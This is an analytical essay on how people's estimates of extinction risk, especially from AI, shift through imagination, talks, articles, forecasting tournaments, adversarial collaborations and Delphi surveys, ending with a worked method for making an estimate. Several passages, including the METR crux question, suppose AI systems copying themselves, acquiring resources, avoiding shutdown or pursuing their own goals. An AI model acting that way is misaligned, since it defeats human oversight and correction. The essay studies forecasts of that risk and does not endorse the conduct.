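People seldom give every outcome equal attention when they reflect on a danger. Someone thinking about extinction will probably start by picturing how it could happen, and that alone can raise their estimate. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than students who had imagined Ford winning did.

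In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, although the two groups predicted similar season records. Carroll thought the effect came from availability, because an event is easier to bring to mind when someone has just imagined it. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined result made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

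Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such studies and proposed a different mechanism. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it is true. This assumption changes how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Unlike unpacking, this effect requires only one scenario. Hirt and Markman (1995) describe the evidence for the effect as consistent.

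Carroll's students had all lived through the same campaign, so better evidence can't have caused the gap between the predictions of those who imagined Carter winning and those who imagined Ford winning. Imagining an outcome could shift estimates of extinction risk in the same way. Suppose two equally informed women both put the risk at 3%. One spends an hour describing how an engineered disease might kill everyone, and raises her estimate to 6%. The other describes how governments might contain the outbreak, and lowers hers to 1%. Both have reflected carefully, but their estimates now differ by a factor of six because they imagined different outcomes.

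Some changes of this kind may still be justified. A chess player can discover a threat by studying the same position for longer, and a person who works through a scenario may likewise notice that a safeguard she was counting on doesn't exist. But a vivid story can feel much like a real discovery. One way to check is to think just as hard about the opposite outcome and see how much of the change remains.

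Herzog and Hertwig based their instructions on "consider the opposite", a technique that has reduced overconfidence in other studies. It needs care when the probability is small, because a person who answers 1% already expects humanity to survive. If she takes "the opposite" to mean extinction, she will spend her time imagining a catastrophe and may well raise her estimate for that reason alone. Herzog and Hertwig avoid this problem by asking whether the first answer was too high or too low.

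### A public talk at Harvard

An argument may give people something new to reflect on. Nate Soares, who had given the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes how the audience's estimates changed.

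Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand what people value better than earlier kinds of AI did. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Before and after the event, people estimated in an anonymous survey the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies continue largely without outside intervention. They chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

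The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. If each range counts as its midpoint, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median overstates how much most people moved, since 54 of the 89 participants gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
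|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before and whose estimate also rose. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections Kestin raised.

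People also became surer of their answers. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But the explanation effect would make people more confident even if they had learned nothing.

### What the talk can and can't establish

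The Harvard survey had no control group, so some people might have changed their answers after an hour of listening to anything, or because they were answering twice. After a talk about the danger, the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the matched sample would underrepresent them. Soares has spent years arguing that the risk is high, and both he and Kestin took part in the event they were evaluating. They acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses.

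The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The event therefore can't show what happens when people with a low estimate first hear the case for a high one.

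The answer options may explain part of that high starting point. The midpoints of the seven ranges average exactly 50%, so random choices would have produced almost the same mean as this audience's before the talk. The audience probably didn't choose at random, given how many thought the risk deserved priority. But anyone who was unsure and picked the middle option would have chosen the 40–60% range.

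The survey also grouped everything below 5% into a single range. A change from one in a million to 4% would not have shown up, while a change from 39% to 41% would have counted as a 20-point rise. The survey could detect a shift from worried to very worried, but it could not distinguish between most of the estimates that superforecasters and the public give for extinction from AI.

The assumption that companies carry on unimpeded raises the figures further, at least for people who expect outside intervention to make AI safer. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% if companies carry on and 10% if governments step in, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. Her overall estimate is 40%, but she would answer the survey with 70%. The survey didn't include a question about how likely intervention was, so nobody can calculate the audience's overall estimates from these answers.

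Even the pattern by familiarity is less secure than it looks, because people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Listeners who changed their minds because of the talk might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and those who heard nothing surprising might have concluded that they had known a lot. Asking before the talk would have ruled this out.

### Articles, videos and written arguments

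Researchers have also tested shorter messages on people who had not sought them out. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group read one news article or watched one video about the risk of extinction from AI. Afterwards, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

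In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The mean estimate rose for every item, by about 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and the smallest followed another *Time* article and one from Fox News. The medians also rose, but for several items much less than the means, so a few people who changed their estimates a lot may account for much of the average rise.

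These surveys started from much lower figures than the Harvard one, and their participants had signed up to take surveys, not to hear about AI. But the surveys still had no control group, and all the participants could tell what the researchers were interested in. The Observatory's main measure in the first study also counted a message as effective for everyone whose estimate rose and as having no effect on everyone else, including those whose estimate fell. If people had answered at random both times, nearly half would have counted as successes. The comparison of means doesn't have this flaw.

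A similar survey today would probably reach fewer people who had never heard the argument. Before they read or watched anything, about 7% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, and about 12% did in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory has since found that awareness is still growing.

Asking people directly whether a message changed their minds is simpler but less reliable. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article. But concern isn't a probability, and people who become more concerned don't necessarily want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most.

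### An argument about music

A control message can show how much of a change comes from an argument's content. In 2024, AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh was the control. It had the same introduction, which presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

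In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised the average by only about 1.3 percentage points. Two of them did worse at raising estimates than the argument about music, and people found only two of them more compelling than that argument. Some answers were hard to make sense of. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

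In the first of the four polls, AI Impacts showed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Whether reading an argument raises or lowers someone's estimate may therefore depend on whether counterarguments appear with it.

The argument that did worst cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%. One reader of the results suggested that this figure had acted as an anchor. The median participant had started at 11%, so for many people 5% was a reason to lower their estimate. Campaigners who quote the figure to alarm people might therefore reassure them.

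AI Impacts did little checking of these results, and only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, so the ranking could easily change in another poll. The responses to the argument about music are more informative, because they show that people can change their estimates, and call an argument fairly compelling, when it gives them no reason to expect a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much larger randomised trial. In three experiments in 2024, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom read either five news headlines with short introductions or no headlines. Depending on the group, the headlines described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, as a source of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or as beneficial.

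Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

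Because participants were assigned at random, these results are better evidence than any of the before-and-after surveys that messages about extinction change opinions. But the experiment didn't measure how much people's probability estimates changed. A rating of 3 out of 5 might mean 1% to one person and 50% to another, and the capability question didn't separate whether AI could cause a disaster from how likely it is to cause one. A few headlines also make a much weaker case than an hour with Soares.

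### Whether the change lasts

A change in someone's estimate would matter much less if it faded within a week. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants, although it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. The Harvard survey did not follow up with participants after the event either.

Evidence from politics suggests that part of a change in opinion can last at least a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions more than a written message did. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the Observatory's rise from 13.5% to 20.3% faded at the same rate, the average estimate would be about 16% after a month. People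 have firmer views on many political issues than on extinction, so the rate could be quite different.

Effects may also be larger in experiments than in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against a person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation changed them by 0.36. Most people come across arguments about extinction only in passing, if at all, so a survey that makes them read one closely may exaggerate how much a year of ordinary news would change their estimates.

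### Whether exposure teaches people or biases them

A sceptic can accept that the arguments raise estimates and conclude that they do so by spreading a bias. Someone who has never thought about extinction from AI may go from having no picture of how it would happen to having a detailed one after an hour's talk, and the picture alone should raise her estimate because of the explanation effect. The usual vocabulary makes the picture easier to form, since "a machine that wants to survive" is simpler to imagine than a program that behaves in ways its designers failed to predict, though both could describe the same system. Some listeners also have a motive to believe the argument, because work that might save humanity feels more important than most jobs.

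If the sceptic is right, long study of existential risk doesn't make someone a better judge of it. The people who have thought most about the danger would also have spent the most time imagining it, often among others who do the same. Their high estimates would come from that exposure, and a newcomer who moved towards them would be adopting their mistake.

Defenders of the arguments reply that newcomers change their minds most because people who already know an argument have already taken it into account. This explanation fits the pattern at Harvard and the results of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But, as with the similar pattern that Grace and colleagues found, people may have learned about AI safety because they were already worried.

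The Harvard pattern doesn't decide the matter, because the sceptic would predict it too. Newcomers have the most to learn from a good argument, but they are also the least able to spot a flawed one. Another detail of the survey seems to me to favour the sceptic slightly. Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar people were, the higher their estimates tended to be. If newcomers had been missing information that raises the estimate, they should have started below the experts and caught up.

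Newcomers and experts may have started with similar estimates because the audience chose to attend. A newcomer who spends an evening at a talk with that title is probably more worried than most newcomers, and experts may have come for other reasons, including to disagree. Only ten people described themselves as experts, so the later gap also depends heavily on people who had merely heard "a great deal" about the subject.

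Research on conspiracy theories offers some support for the view that people learn from arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Even when the AI kept its replies short, belief fell by about 14 points on average. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. So people don't simply give way to anyone who argues with them, at least on subjects where there are facts to discover. The case for extinction from AI relies more on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet, so a listener can check less of it.

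An experiment could separate learning from bias more directly by giving newcomers the best case on each side in random order, giving a control group an irrelevant argument like the one about music, and asking everyone for their estimates again a month later. If people were learning, the order would make little difference, the irrelevant argument would have no effect, and people would keep their new estimates for as long as they remembered the reasons. A newcomer who could predict which way her estimate would move should be suspicious of the change.

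## What months of debate change

A talk or a short article gives people little time to check facts or hear how the other side would reply. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute gave forecasters weeks or months to do both. In each, people who disagreed about the risk from AI debated it and still disagreed widely at the end. The more worried group lowered its estimates somewhat, and the less worried group barely changed its own.

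### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first project was the tournament that accompanied the survey of college graduates. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants first made private forecasts and then debated in teams, revising their numbers and written reasons as they went.

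Participants could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Accuracy is easy to reward when a question resolves within two years, but forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes. For long-term questions, the institute asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and it tried paying bonuses to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive reasons. These bonuses gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but didn't directly reward them for being right about the risk.

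The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead both groups to the same answers. In the final medians reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 9% and 20%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and, in percentage points, furthest apart on AI.

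Their estimates of extinction from AI did move during the tournament.

| Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecast | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Final forecast | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 2.1 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters roughly halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters moved away from them. The change in percentage points makes the debate look fairly successful, but that gap can halve without the ratio changing at all. If both groups had halved their estimates, to 0.25% and 3%, the gap would have fallen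 to 2.75 points and the experts' median would still have been 12 times the superforecasters'.

The organisers cautioned that shifts like these may not be statistically significant. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Evaluators for The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, wanted more statistical analysis than the tournament report contained.

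Dropouts could also have shifted the median estimates. One reader of the report pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose five experts put the risk at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the same people's first and last answers would remove this problem.

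Some former participants complained that engagement was uneven. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details. This person had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, whose notes were hard to follow. Another doubted that people could discuss such complex subjects well in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. These are only a few people's recollections, but they suggest that debate in the tournament was slow and tiring, so a better format might have changed more minds.

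### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project met some of these complaints. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute investigate it together. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

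For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but billions of people live on, so someone who fears that outcome most could give a low estimate without being optimistic.

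The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but only by about 8% in log-odds. The concerned group's final median was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

Much of that small change may have had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. They could have learned this from the news without debating. The project had no control group of similar people who only followed the news, and such a group's estimates might have changed just as much.

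Each side had 11 people, so each median is one person's answer. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results apply more to people with firm opinions than to the many whose estimates lie between 0.1% and 25%.

The two sides seem to have listened to each other. They could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, but their estimates moved less in log-odds. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

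### Looking for a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. A useful crux had to be answerable soon, usually by 2030, and its answer had to change people's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

Before a question is answered, a consistent person's estimate of the risk is already the average of the estimates they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In the institute's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as this one. The institute rates such a question at 5–10% of the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will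 happen.

However, a question that matters to one side may not bring the two sides together. The best question for doing so was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

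An example shows why the expected change is so small. Karger said that the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Not getting the finding should then lower their estimate to about 0.09%, so that the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.1%. The concerned person's figures in the table are invented, assuming that this person gives the finding a 50% chance.

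| Result by 2030 | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| Testers find the abilities | 1% | 30% | 29.0 |
| Testers don't find them | 0.09% | 20% | 19.9 |

Bad news would widen the gap in percentage points, because it would raise both estimates, and the concerned person's by more. Good news would narrow the gap by only a fifth. The expected change depends on whose forecast of the result is right. If bad news has a 50% chance, the average gap afterwards is about 24.5 points, a fall of 2%. If it has a 1% chance, the average is about 20 points, a fall of 20%. Neither person expects their own estimate to change on average, but each expects the other's to change.

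With a perfect crux, both people would agree on what each answer would mean and disagree only about which answer to expect. The institute found few disagreements of that kind. The tournament report had already noted that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. Two topics people often argue about, progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, also turned out to be weak cruxes.

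The two groups were also mostly waiting for different evidence, so settling one group's doubts would often not have settled the other's. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. Another was whether two major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year, perhaps because a war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

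These were the participants' views in the spring of 2023. Several years of progress in AI may have changed them, particularly for sceptics who were waiting for demonstrations.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. Besides extinction caused by AI, these outcomes included AI causing the death of half the population and AI reducing average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

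The two groups also gave nearly the same chance, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

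The sceptics' 30% estimate covers a longer period and a different list of outcomes than their final estimate of 0.12% by 2100, so it doesn't show that they accept the danger and merely expect it later. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years gives about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times their final estimate. They must therefore either expect the yearly risk to be higher after 2100 or put much of the 30% on outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe. Asking both groups about extinction alone over a thousand years would help distinguish between these explanations.

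The survey listed several ways that AI could go badly as separate outcomes, and this unpacking may also have raised the totals. If it raised the sceptics' answers more, some of the new agreement came from the questionnaire.

Even so, the sceptics were more worried than you might expect from their estimate of 0.12%. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, so people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree about what to do.

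### Three rounds of anonymous feedback

Forecasters can also learn one another's views without arguing directly. In a Delphi study, people answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran one with 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

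The experts considered 24 risks, including false information, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. The catastrophic level began at one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. This threshold is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, or even a global one.

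In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings alongside written comments and could revise their own ratings. By the end, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody took new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

Saeri and colleagues focus on the final ratings, so their study is better evidence of where experts still disagreed than of how far the feedback moved them. The experts rated how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk on a five-point scale. The study counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. The experts agreed most on the clearest cases. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

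The experts agreed much less about catastrophes. Most experts' expected level of harm was near the middle of the scale, but they gave very different probabilities to the worst level. They disagreed more about unprecedented risks, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Some thought a disaster caused by AI pursuing its own goals was unlikely but could come very fast, while others thought current designs made it implausible. Each camp had seen the other's reasons through feedback, but they still disagreed.

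Even if the ratings did draw closer over the three rounds, the raters may not have learned anything about the risks. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They see that the median is 10%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their new answers are 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 30%. This halves the range, although the experts have learned only what the others think.

Moving towards the group can be sensible, since other experts may know things you don't, but it can also be conformity. Anonymity prevents people from deferring to a famous name, but a chart still shows everyone where the majority is. Saeri and colleagues argue that the method reduces conformity and helps clear up misunderstandings about definitions, which can make people seem to disagree when they don't. The written reasons help distinguish learning from conformity, because an expert who has learned something should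 be able to name the comment that changed their mind.

Two other features of the study could distort how much the experts' answers appeared to change. The survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, and some experts may have left them unchanged because that took the least effort. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If those with unusual views were more likely to leave, the remaining experts would seem to agree more than the original group did.

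Feedback also can't correct an error that everyone shares. An expert who spread the 100 points evenly across the five levels would give 20% to the catastrophic level, which is close to the highest average in the study. If the format pulled everyone's answers towards equal shares, the charts would have made those answers look well supported.

### Why so little changed

Scholars with opposing theories often change their views slightly when they work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though they often came to a more nuanced view. Those projects usually produce new data for both sides to interpret, while forecasters debating extinction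 by 2100 mostly have only arguments to exchange.

Many participants had probably considered the arguments already, which may also be why the experts at the Harvard talk changed their estimates so little. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, said that most of the tournament's experts arrived with considered views. But this doesn't explain why people who had considered the same arguments gave estimates that differed by a factor of hundreds.

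The participants' starting assumptions are a better explanation. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes it unlikely that humanity will quickly go extinct. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when most large mammals disappeared after humans spread across the continents. Both assumptions are based on real history, and we can't tell which is the right guide from arguments about a particular AI system.

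Bayes' theorem shows how such a difference can survive a good debate. Suppose both sides accept a piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% should then move to about 1%, and a concerned person who starts at 25% should move to about 77%. Their log-odds are as far apart as before, and the gap in percentage points has grown from about 25 to about 76, even though both have responded correctly. To get from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

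In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general. But the pattern could also come from how people use numbers. Someone who regards 1% as the lowest sensible answer will give higher estimates for every rare disaster than someone willing to write 0.001%, even if both think the world is equally fragile. Debating the dangers of AI would not remove that difference either.

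The two sides also disagreed about what should persuade them. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. A sceptic can understand such an argument fully and still not change their estimate, because in their experience long chains of plausible steps often fail. This would explain why the groups changed their estimates so little even though they understood each other well. It also fits the sceptics' willingness to change their minds if AI systems showed dangerous abilities. Neither group's attitude is obviously wrong. Waiting for demonstrations protects people from arguments that are persuasive but wrong, though it works badly for a danger that gives little warning.

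Karger and colleagues propose a less flattering explanation. They find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk that events would embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-term forecasts, but not short-term ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

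Both findings have other possible explanations. A person who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades should make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. Anyone who finds an argument convincing may expect others to find it convincing too. Participants who predicted other people's forecasts best gave lower estimates of every risk, but people who assume that everyone thinks alike will predict better when their own view is common. Sceptics face no more risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 than believers do. The Forecasting Research Institute later found the two sides about equally accurate on short-term questions, so neither had a clearly better record for the other to defer to.

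Group loyalty may also have played a part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the institute recruited the concerned participants in the 2023 project partly through that community. For some people, lowering an estimate might have meant disagreeing with friends and colleagues. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030.

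The institute thinks that last result is more likely to reflect trust in other people's judgement than loyalty. If people whose judgement you trust become much more worried, they have probably seen something you should know about. The tournament's anonymous usernames should also have made it easier to disagree with one's group, and few people did. A future project could test for loyalty by collecting a second set of final estimates that neither teammates nor organisers could trace to anyone. If the groups' estimates were closer together in that set than in the one given under people's names, loyalty would be keeping the named estimates apart.

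## Procedures for making the estimate explicit

People can test an estimate without an opponent by answering the same question in several ways and seeing where their answers disagree. This can expose some mistakes, such as answering a different question from the one asked or forgetting a danger, but it can't prove that the final number is right.

### One person's estimate, step by step

Suppose Ruth has never thought about the probability of human extinction and wants to work out what she believes. The table shows the steps she could take, the error each step should catch, and her estimate after each one. Her figures are invented to illustrate the method and don't show which way real people's estimates would move.

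| Step | Error it should catch | Ruth's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event and the date | Answering a different question | None yet |
| Write down a private first answer | Copying others, or misremembering later | 5% |
| Answer again on a second scale | Effects of the response scale | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Compare with a lottery of known odds | Numbers that don't match how likely the event seems | 0.4% |
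| Look for base rates | Ignoring the historical record | 0.25% |
| Argue the opposite case | Looking for reasons on one side only | 0.5% |
| Split the event into causes | Forgotten causes | 1% |
| Revise | Contradictions between answers | 0.8% |
| Record the reasons | Hindsight, and changes that nobody can trace | 0.8% |

Ruth begins with a feeling that "everything is going to fall apart", which could mean a recession or human extinction. Baum (2020) argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the probability of a catastrophe is tied to its severity, so an estimate has to account for it. Ruth decides to estimate the probability that every human being dies, from any cause, before 2100. A disaster with a few thousand survivors would not count, even if they never rebuilt.

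She then writes down 5% before looking at anyone else's figure, so other people's numbers can't anchor her answer and she can't later convince herself that she had believed something else.

Next she answers in the form "1 in X" and writes 1 in 2,000. Her two answers differ by a factor of 100, much less than the factor of 750,000 between the college graduates' answers. Averaging them would be premature because she doesn't yet know which is closer to what she believes.

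To reach a new estimate, Ruth compares extinction with a lottery. Decision analysts ask people whether they would rather win a prize if an event happens or if they draw a red ball from an urn. They change the number of red balls until the person has no preference, and the share of red balls is then the person's probability for the event. Nobody could collect a prize for extinction, so Ruth only asks herself which is more likely. She thinks drawing a red ball from an urn of 1,000 is clearly more likely than extinction if 10 of the balls are red, and clearly less likely if only one is. She can't decide when four are red, so her new estimate is 0.4%. The numbers in the urn could also act as anchors, so she works down from many red balls and then up from one to see whether she stops at the same number.

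Ruth now looks for base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. About half of her 0.4% came from asteroids and volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which would put it below about 0.08% for the rest of the century. Ruth therefore cuts her estimate for asteroids and volcanoes from 0.2% to 0.05%, which brings her total to 0.25%.

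She leaves the other half unchanged, because base rates are much less reliable for dangers that people create. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

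The next step is to argue the opposite case. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, propose that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In their two experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did, both when they took in new evidence about social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler et al. (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, report that the technique also counteracts anchoring.

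Ruth already thinks that humanity will almost certainly survive, so she uses Herzog and Hertwig's version and asks whether her figure is too high or too low. She spends ten minutes on each possibility. Her figure might be too high because a disaster would have to reach every remote island to cause extinction. It might be too low because the wars and plagues that reassure her all happened before anyone could design a virus. The second point troubles her more, so she raises her estimate to 0.5%.

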